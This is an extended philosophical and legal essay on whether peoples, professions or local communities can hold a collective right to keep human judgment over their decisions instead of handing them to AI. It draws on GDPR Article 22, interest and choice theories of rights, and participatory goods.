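# Collective and Group Rights to Keep Human Judgment over Society's Decisions

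## Individual and collective claims to human judgment

Laws in many countries now let a person ask that a human, not a machine alone, decide a matter that affects her, such as a loan or a benefits claim. A separate, older debate in philosophy and law concerns group rights, which a group holds as a whole rather than through its individual members. A nation's claim to govern itself is the usual example. A collective right to human judgment would combine the two ideas. A people, a profession or a town would hold, as a group, a right that humans keep making its decisions and that nobody hands them wholesale to artificial intelligence (AI).

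In a hypothetical town of 20,000 people, the council lets an AI system decide benefits claims, planning permits and minor offences. The one safeguard is that any resident who receives a ruling can ask a human officer to review it, and the officer can overturn it. If the safeguard works, few if any residents have a grievance. One gets her housing benefit in five minutes and is happy. Another loses, asks for a review and wins. A third loses, asks for a review and loses again, but a human has now decided his case. Most people never applied for anything.

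The town may still be worse off. Before the change, officers and councillors had to decide what the planning rules meant, such as how much shade an extension may cast on the garden next door, and defend their answer at public meetings. Now a model interprets the rules, and its interpretation can change when the supplier updates the software. Reviews will mostly not reveal the change, because people who win don't ask for a review. The neighbour whose garden is shaded received no ruling, so she has nothing to ask an officer to review. The officers also lose practice. After ten years, the few who remain will have seen only disputed files, and when they retire the town may have nobody who knows how to run a benefits office.

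In *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, the political theorist Ziyaad Bhorat argues that automated decisions also take deliberation away from ordinary people, who become good citizens partly by practising it. He doesn't measure this effect, and it could be small in a town where only a dozen people have ever sat on the planning committee.

Human judgment also has drawbacks. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool (software that finds patterns in past data) to locate defective water pipes and went back to having people choose where to dig. The legal scholar Aziz Huq reports in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that people found defective pipes at a far lower rate than the tool had. The residents got roughly what a collective right to human judgment would secure, and some presumably waited longer for safe water as a result.

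### What one person can demand

The best-known individual right is in Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), the EU's main law on personal data. The article gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for her or affects her to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with her, if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or if she has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. When a law authorises the decision, the article sets no such minimum and leaves the safeguards to that law.

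The imaginary town would probably rely on a law, so its offer of human review may go beyond what Article 22 requires. Its minor offences may fall outside the article, since, as Huq notes, the GDPR does not apply to criminal investigations.

Lawyers also disagree about whether Article 22 forbids such decisions outright or gives each person a right that she must invoke. *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) stresses that the choice has far-reaching consequences. If Article 22 is a prohibition, a town that makes such decisions without a valid exception breaks the law even if no one complains, which comes closer to protecting its residents as a group. But a resident's consent still lifts the prohibition for that resident.

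A recent attempt at reform has not settled the dispute. The member states dropped a proposal to weaken Article 22 from an early compromise draft, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary by the digital rights group EDRi. The Council of the EU's April 2026 working paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, describes a text that keeps both the article's prohibition, with limited exemptions, and its rights-based character. The text would make the contract exception easier to use, because a company would not have to show that only a machine could take the decision. The member states have since agreed their negotiating position, and talks with the European Parliament will start once its members agree theirs, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

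Such rules also exist outside Europe. Yuval Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023), traces the idea to a French law of 1978 and finds versions in China's data protection law of 2021 and in an African Union treaty in force since 2023. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, sorts the proposals into three forms: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a human decide instead, and a right to exclude machines from particular kinds of decision. A person can use the first two in her own case, but an exclusion, such as a rule that no machine may decide guilt in a criminal trial, applies to everyone's case at once.

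Huq considers four grounds for an individual right to a human decision: accuracy across the population, the affected person's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the complaint that machines give no reasoned or individual treatment, and harms that spill over onto others. He concludes that none of them supports a general right. He would usually favor a court-enforceable right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" instead, and he would use the technical limits of predictive tools to determine where machines should not decide. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* restates his position as a right to better decisions, whether from humans or machines.

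Limits of that kind move whenever the technology improves, so any claim to human judgment that the town rests on them weakens every year. The town's loss is also mostly spillover harm, which Huq rejects as a general ground for giving a right to the person whose case is being decided. That leaves open whether the people harmed could hold a right together.

Shany is far more sympathetic and expects the right to a human decision to become a universal human right. *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (2025) connects it with dignity, the right to be treated with respect as a human person. But he concedes that human rights bodies, which work through individual victims, are largely ineffective against the many AI harms that are dispersed and hard to see. The remedies he discusses include non-binding international standards and regular review of companies' human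 rights policies.

In its contest and opt-out forms, the individual right applies to one case at a time. A resident brings her own file and, if she succeeds, gets a human decision on it. She cannot use the right to make the council keep trained officers or to reopen the decision on her neighbor's permit. Almost any human can satisfy the right, whether a contractor two hundred miles away whom the council pays to review appeals or someone who lives in the town and has to face its voters.

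### Judgment and the degrees of handing it over

Human judgment means a person weighing reasons to reach a decision that others can hold them accountable for. Whether the pipe under a given street is defective is a question of fact rather than a judgment, and a tool may answer it better than an engineer. Deciding which streets to dig up first, when a city cannot afford to dig up all of them, is a judgment. The city can buy the tool's predictions and still make that decision itself.

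Some writers would add to this definition. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, and they criticise the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They may be right, but the definition does not need these considerations. Even if an AI system weighed reasons as well as any official, it could not lose its seat at the next election or face a disciplinary hearing, so it would not meet the requirement to answer for the decision.

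A group can hand over its judgment to different degrees, and the mildest is to take advice from a tool. Nevada planned such a system for unemployment benefits. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), the tool would read hearing transcripts and documents and recommend that the state approve, deny or modify a claim, and a human referee would review each recommendation and sign the ruling. Officials hoped to cut the time per ruling from three hours to five minutes. A referee who disagreed would have to revise the document, and the department would then investigate the discrepancy. The referee would formally decide every case, but agreeing would be easier than disagreeing, and it is doubtful how carefully she could weigh the reasons in five minutes. She would still be accountable for the rulings, even though she had contributed little judgment to them.

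The next degree is a decision with human override, where the AI ruling takes effect unless a person changes it. The imaginary town uses this arrangement. Although officers can step in, this is a wholesale transfer, meaning that the group has given AI a whole class of its decisions rather than single cases or an advisory role.

Further along, the AI ruling is final and no officer reviews it. The transfer is revocable if the group keeps both the legal power and the practical ability to undo it. A council may be able to cancel its contract at ninety days' notice and still be stuck, because the officers have gone, the case records exist only in the supplier's format and a decade of permits rests on the system's interpretation of the rules. Crootof (2019) named this danger in the title of *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In*. The transfer becomes irrevocable once either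 the power or the ability is lost, which can happen to a town without anyone having voted for it.

The steps overlap. Huq points out that the line between human and machine decisions is less clear than it looks, because people design and deploy the machine. He thinks claims to a human decision are really about when humans take part. For a group, it also matters which humans take part. If the supplier's engineers set the threshold for "too much shade", people exercised judgment, but they were not the town's people.

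### A right, or only a good policy

The losses in the town might show only that the council made a poor choice. A council has reason to adopt a good policy, but it may drop that policy when money runs short without wronging anyone in particular. A right, by contrast, puts someone under a duty, and the holder has a complaint of her own if that person breaks it. Successful protest does not prove a right. Bhorat describes how Pick n Pay, a large South African retailer, scrapped a trial of self-checkout machines after the country's biggest union federation threatened a boycott in 2016. The federation won because it was strong. If the workers had a right, the company would have owed them the same even if they had no union.

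Philosophers explain what a right is in two main ways. According to the choice theory, also called the will theory, having a right means controlling someone else's duty, so only beings able to choose can hold rights. H. L. A. Hart called such a right-holder "a small scale sovereign", as quoted in Leif Wenar's entry on rights in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If you own a bicycle, I have a duty not to ride it, and you can release me from that duty. The interest theory bases rights on welfare, so that someone has a right when an interest of theirs is reason enough to place others under a duty. A newborn has no rights under the choice theory because it can't control anyone's duties, but it has a right to be fed under the interest theory because its interest in being fed is reason enough to place its parents under a duty to feed it.

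The choice theory has trouble explaining how the town could hold a right. It requires someone to control the council's duty, and the obvious candidate is the council itself, since it acts for the residents. But then the council releases itself from the duty when it votes to bring in the AI system, and no wrong occurs. If the law made the duty impossible to waive, a strict choice theorist would say that the law protected something valuable but that nobody held a right any longer.

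The interest theory can accommodate such a claim more easily. One resident's interest in who decides her neighbours' permits is real but slight, and seems too weak to put a whole council under a duty, so the claim would have to draw on the interests of many residents taken together. Nieswandt (2016), in *Authority and Interest in the Theory of Right*, argues that interest theorists put into the definition of a right what belongs to the justification of a practice. Here, the residents' interests may well justify the practice of employing human officers, but it doesn't follow that the residents have a right to it.

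Human judgment in the town also looks like a public good, such as street lighting, which no one in the group can be shut out of and which one person's use does not reduce. Officers who know the rules and can explain them benefit every resident, including those who never file a claim. Public goods tend to be undersupplied. If each of *n* residents gains *b* a year from a good that costs *C*, the good is worth having when *nb* is greater than *C*, but no resident will pay for it alone when *b* is less than *C*. Suppose each of the 20,000 residents values a trained human office at £30 a year and the office costs £400,000. Together they gain £600,000, but each still does better by taking the five-minute ruling and leaving others to keep the officers in practice. If many residents make this choice, the office can empty, even though the choice is sensible for each of them.

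That is a strong argument for paying for the office out of taxes but a weak one for a right, since a town that switches off half its street lamps may be foolish without violating anyone's rights. Defenders of a collective right need something more, and they might find it in the idea of a participatory good. People produce and enjoy such a good, like a conversation or a team game, by taking part together.

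### The claim in four parts

The full claim is that a group has a right, against some party, that AI not take over a certain class of the group's decisions beyond a certain degree, and that the group can or cannot give up this right. Any part of this claim could be wrong even if the others are right.

Who holds the right to human judgment depends partly on what a group is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* divides defenders of group rights into those who treat the group as a single entity with its own standing (the corporate conception) and those who think the members hold the right jointly (the collective conception). On either view, someone must be able to say who belongs to the group. A town's residents, for example, change every year, and a commuter who gets a parking fine there is not one of them.

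In its most demanding form, a right to human judgment requires a human to decide every case. A more modest version would require only that a community stay able to decide for itself, which rules out an irrevocable transfer of its decisions to AI and permits nearly everything short of that. *The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) instead defends a power for individuals and communities to shape the aims, data and risk limits of the AI systems that affect them, which it distinguishes from individual rights to contest a decision. This is a collective claim to govern AI, so a community could use the power, after full discussion, to hand over every decision it makes to AI.

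The duty could fall on the town's own council, a national government that orders councils to automate, or the company that sells the system. Residents might also have a duty, such as serving on a panel or accepting a slower ruling. Holding the national government to a duty looks much like ordinary self-government. A duty on residents is harder to defend, because it may fall on a claimant who needs her benefit by Friday.

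Accounts differ on whether the holder of a right to human judgment can waive it. Article 22 lets an individual consent to an automated decision, whereas Shany counts inalienability among the characteristics of a human right. If a town can waive its right by majority vote, the right protects it from outsiders and from carelessness but not from its own deliberate choice. If it cannot, today's residents bind later ones to human officials, even if the later residents do not want them. Philosophers still dispute whether a right can exist if its holder cannot waive it, and the choice theory gives the main reason for doubt.

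The groups most likely to hold a collective right to human judgment are peoples, professions and local communities. A people, a political community that governs itself or claims to, usually has institutions that can speak and vote for it. A profession, such as medicine or law, has shared standards and often a legal monopoly over certain tasks, but it also has jobs to protect. Huq mentions a nurses' union that urged patients to insist on human medical judgment, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much such a campaign is meant to help patients. A local community, like the town, has the weakest legal position because its council usually has only the powers that a higher government grants it. But its residents may be the first to notice that nobody at the town hall can still explain a refusal.

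## Which groups can hold a right

If the town wrongs its residents as a group by handing its rulings to AI, someone must be able to make the complaint. On the corporate conception, the town itself makes it, much as a company sues in its own name. On the collective conception, the 20,000 residents make it together, and "the town" is only a short name for them. The choice between these conceptions affects whether the right survives when people move away and whether residents can hold it against their own council.

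### The group as a single holder

The corporate conception starts from the fact that some groups outlast all their members. The philosopher Peter French, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, distinguishes an "aggregate", such as the people at a bus stop, from a "conglomerate", such as an army or an oil company. The rights of an aggregate are just the rights of the people in it. A conglomerate has offices, rules and a procedure for reaching decisions, so it remains the same body as people join and leave. If an oil company pollutes a river, its duty to clean up cannot be fully divided among the people who work there now. French adds that a conglomerate can form intentions, decide rationally and change its conduct in response to moral criticism. He therefore considers it a full moral person, with rights as well as responsibilities.

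Dwight Newman, a Canadian legal scholar, requires less of a group. His "collectivity" needs central values and a structure that distinguishes members from non-members, so hockey teams and cultural groups qualify. It holds rights because it has interests, which are whatever makes its life as a collectivity go better. Newman (2012), in *Value Collectivism, Collective Rights, and Self-Threatening Theory*, gives the example of a language minority that controls its own schools. Few members benefit directly, and many get extra work, but the community flourishes over the long run and its members' lives go better as a result. Newman calls such an interest irreducibly collective because members have it only through belonging to the group.

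The town's planning committee fits this description fairly well. Few people enjoy serving on it, and a resident who never takes part may still be better off in a town that works out its own rules.

Newman rejects the "value collectivism" of the legal theorist Miodrag Jovanović, who holds that a group can have inherent value whatever it contributes to its members' well-being. Newman's own "service principle" says that a group's claims on its members must serve those members' interests. Robb objects in *Critical Notice* (2012) that Newman treats autonomy as one value competing with others, which makes his framework of little use to Kantians, who see autonomy as more basic. A Kantian would not let the town's interest in its committee simply outweigh a resident's freedom.

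The town example also raises a problem specific to the corporate conception. A town acts through its council, so if the town holds the right and the council's vote counts as the town's act, the town has a right against itself, which most philosophers assume is impossible. The town could still hold the right against a national ministry that ordered the council to automate, but not against a council that automated on its own initiative, as this one did.

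### The members as joint holders

The collective conception puts the council on the other side. The residents hold the right, and the council, as an office that some of them happen to fill, owes the duty. Joseph Raz gave the most influential statement of this view. He says that a collective right exists when three conditions hold:

- The interests of human beings justify placing someone under a duty.
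- What the right secures is a public good, and people's interest in that good comes from their belonging to the group.
- No single member's interest in the good is enough to justify the duty.

Peter Jones, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry and named the two conceptions, illustrates the idea with a city where traffic is dangerous. One pedestrian's interest in safe walkways can't oblige the city to build them, but the interests of all the pedestrians together might.

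Whether the town's residents meet the duty condition depends on which duty they have in mind. Suppose the council has to keep enough trained officers and readable records to take the planning decisions back. That costs money (£400,000 a year in the earlier example) but leaves the quick rulings in place. A duty to have a human decide every permit and every benefits claim would cost far more, and it would delay payments to claimants who need money by Friday, whose interests also count. The case for that duty is weaker still on questions of fact. Residents of Flint presumably had some interest in people choosing where to dig, but it's hard to believe that it outweighed their interest in finding the lead. So the modest duty can plausibly meet the condition, at least for decisions that call for judgment, but the demanding one probably fails it for most of what a town hall does.

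The town meets the first part of Raz's condition about public goods, since a working human office is a public good. The second part requires the interest to be one that people have as members of the group. Residents seem to have such an interest in having the town's rules interpreted by people whom they can question and vote out, or whose places they can take. An interest in a correct ruling on the extension next door does not qualify, because anybody with a garden would have it and a machine may serve it better. A liking for human voices on the telephone does not qualify either.

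Jones doubts that people must already belong to a group before they can hold a right together. The pedestrians in his example are a group only because they share an interest in walkways. If he is right, everyone bound by the town's decisions could share in the right, including the commuter with the parking fine. But it seems odd for the commuter to share an interest in being able to vote the decision-makers out, since the commuter has no vote.

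One resident's interest in having a human decide about shade on gardens is clearly too weak on its own to put the town under a duty. A defendant's interest in having a human decide her guilt may well be strong enough to bind the state, and in that case, under Raz's conditions, she has an individual right and there is no collective one. A collective right of this kind therefore fits best where a class of decisions matters a little to each person and a lot to everyone together, such as how the town reads its planning rules or which streets it repairs first. The criminal trial is a bad lead example for advocates of such a right, unless they mean some other interest, such as the rest of the community's interest in how it punishes.

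Even where all three conditions hold, Adina Preda doubts that they produce a right. In *Group rights and shared interests* (Preda, 2013), she asks what sharing an interest adds to it. Raz's conditions amount to saying that one resident's interest weighs less than the burden the duty places on others, but that all the residents' interests added together weigh at least as much. Sharing might make each interest weightier, but Preda finds that mysterious. She compares a crowd with one shared interest to an orchestra whose players all play the same note, which is louder but still the same note. Alternatively, sharing might only add more interests of the same modest weight. She accepts that interests added together in this way can justify a duty, since it may be right to save many people from paralysis before saving one from death. But then the argument establishes the duty first and attaches the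 right to it afterwards, whereas interest theorists usually claim that rights come first and ground duties.

An interest theorist could answer that the summed interests come before the duty and explain it, and that nothing more is needed. Preda would presumably say that this shows only that interests come before the duty, not that rights do. The council owes the duty either way, but the residents could lose their standing as the people it wrongs when it breaks the duty, and that standing was the difference between a right and a good policy.

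She also points out that a group whose members hold a right jointly can't hold it against those members, because each would then have a right partly against herself. Residents could therefore demand that the council provide trained officers, but not that reluctant residents sit on a planning panel.

### A people, a profession and a town

A people organised as a state has the strongest claim, but the holder could be either the state or the people. The state is an organised body that other states deal with as one party, and the people can exist without it. Many consider the Kurds a nation although they have no state, and the Poles one nation throughout the periods when they had lost theirs. The distinction matters if a government installs an AI administration over its own people, because the state would then be the wrongdoer and only the people could complain. If a foreign power imposed the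 system, state and people would have the same complaint.

Preda concludes that a whole population, understood as a collection of individuals who share an interest in governing themselves, has no collective right on the interest theory. Defenders of such a right have to claim that the population is a community with moral standing of its own, which may be hard to show for a state made up of several nations. Virginia Held makes this claim for nations. *Some Confusions Concerning Collective Rights* (Hartney 1991) reports that she also thinks we owe it to humanity as a whole to keep it in existence, and that this obligation correlates with a collective right. Preda finds the choice theory less troublesome here, because any group organised around a coherent decision procedure can hold rights under it, without the assumption that the group has a life of its own. But a holder who can choose can also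 choose to give the right away. International law already grants peoples self-determination, but this doesn't establish that they would have a moral claim without the law.

A regulated profession has a clear membership. A medical council, for example, keeps a register and can strike a doctor off. But the council, rather than the profession, has the decision procedure that French requires of a conglomerate. The council often exists to protect patients and may discipline doctors against the wishes of most of them. An association that doctors run themselves is a better candidate to speak for the profession.

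Jovanović would exclude such an association because he reserves collective rights for groups that exist before any law defines them, such as nations and religious communities. He treats trade unions as created by law. Newman replies that workers whom a statute forbids to unionise may already share an identity and a sense of justice. If a court struck down the statute and they formed a union, it would be odd to say that legal recognition had ended their claim to a collective right. He also points out that a union can have a right to strike even when the strike goes against the interests of particular workers. A profession could likewise have a right to refuse to hand its judgment to AI, even though some members would earn more by doing so.

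Literary translators have no regulator, and anyone may call herself a literary translator. Under the choice theory, they cannot hold a right as a group because nothing they do counts as the group's decision. But Michael McDonald thinks a shared understanding among people that norms bind them to one another is enough to make them a group for moral purposes, and many translators do feel bound by common standards of fidelity. Raz's account again depends on which interest they share as members. An interest in keeping alive a craft that depends on translators reading and criticising each other's work fits that account better than an interest in being paid, which each translator has individually, like any worker.

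Raz also lets outsiders' interests help ground a right, so readers who want human translations would strengthen the translators' claim. But they would also weaken it, because if the right rests mainly on the public's interest, then the public has the grievance when a profession sells its judgment for a good price. The same reasoning applies to doctors.

The town has the opposite problem from the translators. Its council gives it a decision procedure and a legal personality, but its residents keep changing. Newman objects that if the present residents hold a right jointly, there is a new holder every time someone moves in or out. Preda makes the same point by comparing joint holding to lifting heavy furniture, where each person's effort is necessary and only all of them together suffice. If joint holding works like that, a right of cyclists to a cycle path would disappear or exclude newcomers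 whenever the group changed.

But a group can have more members than it needs to hold a right, just as six people can carry a sofa that needs only four. In the town, each resident valued the human office at £30 and the office cost £400,000. If those sums represent the weight of the interests and the burden of the duty, the interests of any 13,334 residents outweigh the burden. More than 6,000 people could leave without changing that result, and no particular person is necessary. Jones similarly replies that changing membership matters little in practice as long as the interest continues from one set of members to the next.

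Another way to define the town is by who depends on whom. Cripps, in *Collectivities without Intention*, defines a collectivity as a set of people who in fact depend on one another to satisfy goals, purposes or fundamental interests. Members need not be aware that they belong, so babies count. Neighbours who share drains, roads and sunlight depend on one another in this way whether or not they have met. Neighbours on opposite sides of the municipal boundary also do to some extent, so the definition gives no reason why only one side should share in the right.

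### Parliaments and other institutions

People do not usually call a parliament's rights group rights, although a parliament is a group of people. Jones suggests this is because, once we separate a group from its members, as we do with a formally constituted body, it becomes doubtful whether the right belongs to a group or to an institution. French's list of conglomerates includes the United States Congress, so his theory does not make this distinction.

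One way to tell whether a body holds a right for itself or for others is to ask who is wronged if it gives the right up. Suppose a parliament votes to let an AI system set the national budget, with no power to amend the result. The members chose to give up part of their job, so if the vote wrongs anyone, it wrongs the citizens for whom the parliament held the power. The parliament's right to decide is then an institutional right, justified by the citizens' interests. By contrast, a choir that votes to replace its singers with recordings may be foolish, but it is giving up something of its own.

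The same question applies to the regulator and the town council. Both hold legal powers that others depend on, and both could be content with a transfer of those powers that harms those others. Such an institution is a useful guardian of a right to human judgment because it can go to court immediately, which a scattered population cannot. But it would be a poor owner of the right, so its consent should not settle the matter.

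Green's *Two Views of Collective Rights* (1991) distinguishes the rights of collective agents from rights to collective goods. Green accepts both kinds, but argues that only rights to collective goods can serve the political purposes people expect of collective rights, and that even they can do so only in part. A right to human judgment would rely on this second kind, with the council or the parliament as the agent that enforces it.

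### Individualist objections

Jan Narveson makes the most basic objection to group rights. He writes that only individuals "can literally have values", and that only they reason and deliberate. In his view, a group is a number of people, and crediting it with a right beyond theirs treats the group as an extra person.

A group can reach a decision that none of its members agrees with, even when the decision is based only on their opinions. Imagine three councillors on a planning panel and a building extension that must satisfy rules on shade, drainage and parking. Each councillor thinks the extension breaks one rule, but each has a different rule in mind. All three would refuse the permit. But if the panel votes on each rule separately, the extension passes every vote by two to one and gets its permit. The philosopher Christian List relies on formal results of this kind in *Group Agency and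 Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In *Taking Group Rights Carefully* (2002), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron adds that "the group decides by majority rule" does not mean the same as "most of its members decided", because a rule has to turn the members' votes into a result.

Narveson's point about values is stronger. Michael Hartney starts from a similar premise, that only the lives of individual human beings have ultimate value, and concludes that groups have no moral rights. The collective conception can accept the premise and reject the conclusion, because it counts only the interests of members and gives the group no separate standing. Narveson's claim that only individuals literally reason also implies that once a town's people stop reasoning about its rules, the town cannot still be reasoning about them by other means.

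Carl Wellman argues that even an organised group lacks the kind of agency that holding a right requires. This matters a great deal on the choice theory, where a right-holder has to control someone else's duty. List offers a reason to think that Wellman is wrong about organised groups. Economists model firms, and scholars of international relations model states, as agents that pursue goals, and they can't explain the behaviour of either nearly as well without doing so. List takes this as provisional evidence that the agency is real, just as physicists' need for gravity in their explanations is evidence that gravity exists. His argument supports the claim that a state or a town with a council has agency, but it doesn't extend to translators, or to a people whose government has turned against it.

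Rights for groups that cannot act have to rest on the interest theory, under which a holder need not be an agent. Keith Graham points out that a group can be treated justly or unjustly, and can flourish or fail to, without being able to act. But such a group still needs someone to speak for it, so Wellman's objection raises the practical question of who that would be.

Other critics, including Chandran Kukathas and Waldron, object that the boundaries of ethnic and cultural groups shift and overlap. Each group contains smaller groups and belongs to larger ones, and a law that grants rights to one of them may create the group it is meant to recognise. Waldron finds no logical difficulty in group rights and insists only that defenders identify distinct communities with interests important enough to impose duties on others.

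The objection is weaker for a right about decisions, because the people with the interest are those the decisions govern, and a jurisdiction has a boundary, even if an arbitrary one. Newman would add that law may legitimately help create a group and that the group is no less real for it. Still, a government can redraw a boundary that it drew. If it merged the town with a larger neighbour that was happy with its AI system, the town's 20,000 residents would become a minority within the new holder, and the collective right would seem to have moved to people who don't want it. The collective conception has no good answer to this, whereas the corporate conception at least allows the complaint that the merger abolished the group that held the right.

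James Griffin argues, case by case, that supposed group rights either are not rights or reduce to the rights of individuals. Preda shows how such a reduction might work. A right to a public good that benefits people individually may be a bundle of individual rights, each to a fair share of resources, and these oblige the authorities to provide the good only when enough people's claims support it. On this account, cyclists have no group right to a cycle path, but each has an individual claim, and when there are enough such claims, a path is the way to honour them all.

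If the town's right were reduced to individual rights, each resident would have a claim to live under rules that accountable people interpret. If that claim is strong enough to bind the council by itself, a single resident could insist on human officers against the wishes of the other 19,999. Jones raises the same worry about a nation in which one person alone has the right that the nation govern itself, and so has a right over his compatriots' lives that they lack. If the claim binds the council only when many others press it too, the bundle of claims comes close to Raz's collective right in practice, and differs mainly in that each person could trade her share for something else. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another reason against the reduction. An individual's right of self-determination covers only her own life, so combining many such rights doesn't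 create authority over a shared life. Denise Réaume would add that the kind of good matters, since people can enjoy some goods only together.

Griffin's other possibility, that the claim is not a right at all, remains open. None of these replies shows that the interest in human judgment is important enough to impose a duty on anyone. A council could also adopt the modest duty out of prudence, and outsiders could not tell it apart from a council that adopted the duty because it recognized a right.

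### When a group decides through AI

AI creates a difficulty that older writers on group rights had no reason to consider. List defines an intentional agent as something that has representations of how things are and of how it would like them to be, and can act on the two together. Organised groups meet this definition, and AI systems can too. He even describes group agents as a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on people and rules instead of electronics.

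If the council replaced its planning committee with a model, the town would still have records of current conditions and a local plan that sets its goals, and it would still grant and refuse permits. It would also have the internal decision structure that French's theory requires, with the model as part of it. Anyone who sued over a permit would face the same defendant as before. The town would therefore still be making decisions as a corporate body, and if the right protected only its power to decide, it would have lost nothing. Any loss would fall on the residents, so it seems that a right to human judgment must rest on the members' interests.

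There are two ways to resist this inference. The first starts from a difference that List concedes in a note, that people make up a group agent but only cause an AI system to exist. A committee's decision depends on what its members think at the time, while a running model's ruling does not depend on what its makers think at the time. List compares the makers of an AI system to the parents of an adult, who shaped her but do not make her choices. If so, a permit issued by the model may not be the town's decision, just as her choices are not her parents' choices.

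This argument is hard to maintain for a single class of decisions. The councillors still write the local plan and can cancel the contract, and a town that lets an outside lawyer settle its disputes has not stopped acting. The argument gains strength as the transfer spreads. If nothing any resident or councillor thought could change anything the town did, the body acting under the town's name would no longer be a group of people. The corporate conception therefore gives grounds by itself for objecting to a transfer that is both total and irrevocable, but little ground for objecting to the transfer of one committee's decisions.

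The other way concerns blame. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, Storrs-Fox considers organisations in which AI agents fill some of the roles. He thinks that a group understands moral matters through its human members, and that a mixed group is culpable for a particular act only if humans played an appropriate part in bringing it about. A town might not be blameworthy for permit refusals that its model made without human involvement. On French's view, a corporate body has rights because it is a moral person who can answer criticism, so it would seem to have its own reason to keep people appropriately involved in its decisions.

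An interest in being open to blame is odd, though, because escaping blame is usually a benefit. The people who want the town to be answerable are the ones it has treated badly, and their interest is not the town's. This reason for keeping human judgment may not last, either. Storrs-Fox relies on AI systems being unable to grasp moral matters, at least now and in the near future, while List sees no barrier in principle to an electronic moral agent. If someone built one, a town could keep its responsibility without any human judgment. The matter is far from settled, and Storrs-Fox opened the Institute for Ethics in AI's Oxford conference, *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency* (2025), by asking whether a mixed group can be blameworthy.

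A defender of the corporate conception also can't claim that the humans who remain in the council are the group that holds the right. Storrs-Fox compares them to a company's left-handed employees, who may have no goals or decisions of their own apart from the company, and who wouldn't gain any if AI replaced all the right-handed staff. Raz's conditions don't require a group to have its own goals or decisions. Left-handed employees can share an interest, for instance in left-handed scissors, without being an agent.

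The inference therefore holds for partial transfers. The corporate body's own interests either survive the change or turn out to be someone else's. The members need not hold the right themselves, however. In Raz's example, a journalist's right not to reveal her sources rests partly on the public's interest in the free flow of information, and Newman notes that her newspaper has the same right for the same reason. List would allow organisations only "derivative" rights, which exist because they serve beings who matter in themselves, and he counts neither companies nor present AI systems among those beings. A university may own buildings because this benefits students and the public. Similarly, the town could hold the right to human judgment in its own name for the sake of its residents. If the council signed the right away to save money, it would then be giving up something it held for them.

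## Judging together as a good no one can have alone

If the town holds a right for its residents' sake, the residents must stand to lose something that a competent AI system can't provide. That can't be correct permit decisions, since the system may get more of them right than the officers did. A trained human office is a better candidate, but as an ordinary public good it makes a better case for a policy than for a right. Defenders of a collective right therefore turn to participatory goods, a term coined by the legal scholar Denise Réaume, who argued that if anybody has a right to such a good, a group does.

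### Clean air and five-a-side football

Clean air is a public good, but each resident benefits from it individually and would benefit just as much if nobody else did. Réaume therefore accepts that individuals can have rights to clean air, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A factory that pollutes the air wrongs each resident individually.

Réaume defines a participatory good as a public good that a person can enjoy only if others also enjoy it, and that the people taking part produce and enjoy at the same time. Friendship is an example, because nobody can have a friendship that the other person doesn't have. At a concert, any listener could enjoy the music with every other seat empty, so the music is a public good for the audience but not a participatory one. Playing as an orchestra is a participatory good for the players, because a violinist loses it if the others stop,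 even if she keeps playing.

Marmor (2001), in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?*, draws a similar distinction. He calls a good collective if it takes joint action to produce, as national security does. Clean air in remote countryside is a public good but not a collective one, since nobody has to do anything to keep it clean. He calls a good common if a person can enjoy it only along with others who share in it, and his examples include solidarity and democracy. He is less sure than Réaume that the people who enjoy such a good must also produce it, since readers enjoy literature that other people write. This affects how many residents have a stake in the town's judging. Someone who follows the planning committee in the local paper and takes sides, but never speaks, may share in a common good that she does little to produce.

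Jeremy Waldron makes a stronger claim about communal goods. As Marmor reports it, Waldron thinks such a good has worth only for the members considered together, so no single member's benefit can ground a right to it. Marmor replies that Waldron has confused a property of the group with a benefit to the group. One of Waldron's own examples is the conviviality of a party, which is a property of the party but benefits the guests. Similarly, a town can govern itself, but any benefit goes to its residents. Marmor seems right, and his correction fits the collective conception, which counts only the members' interests. But it also removes Waldron's reason for thinking that the right must belong to a group. If the good benefits each resident, perhaps each resident has a right to it.

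### Why one person could not have the right

Réaume's argument against that possibility, which Morauta (2005) reconstructs in *Rights and Participatory Goods*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can enjoy a participatory good alone.
2. A right to such a good is a right to the good itself. It goes beyond a freedom to join in or a claim that nobody shut the door, both of which one person can have.
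3. If one person had a right to the good itself, other people would have a duty to take part in it with her.
4. Nobody can have that duty.
5. So no individual has a right to a participatory good, and any right to one must be a group's.

The conclusion is conditional, because Réaume doesn't claim that people have a right to every participatory good. A convivial party is a participatory good, for example, but nobody has a right to one.

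The opening step follows from the definition if "enjoy" means having one's interest in the good satisfied, which is how Morauta reads it. In this sense, a resident can enjoy the good of judging together even if every planning meeting bores them.

People disagree about step four, for which Réaume gives two reasons. The first is that the duty would be too heavy. A minority that wants to keep its language alive can't oblige reluctant people to speak it. The second is that some goods need willing participants, and she thinks no one can have an obligation to be willing. Marmor doubts the second reason. Parents may have a duty to love their children although nobody can make them, and schools pass on a good deal of culture to unwilling children. His own objection is moral. He says that giving one person a right to a common good puts others under a duty to value what she values, and that a liberal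 society should let adults choose their own values.

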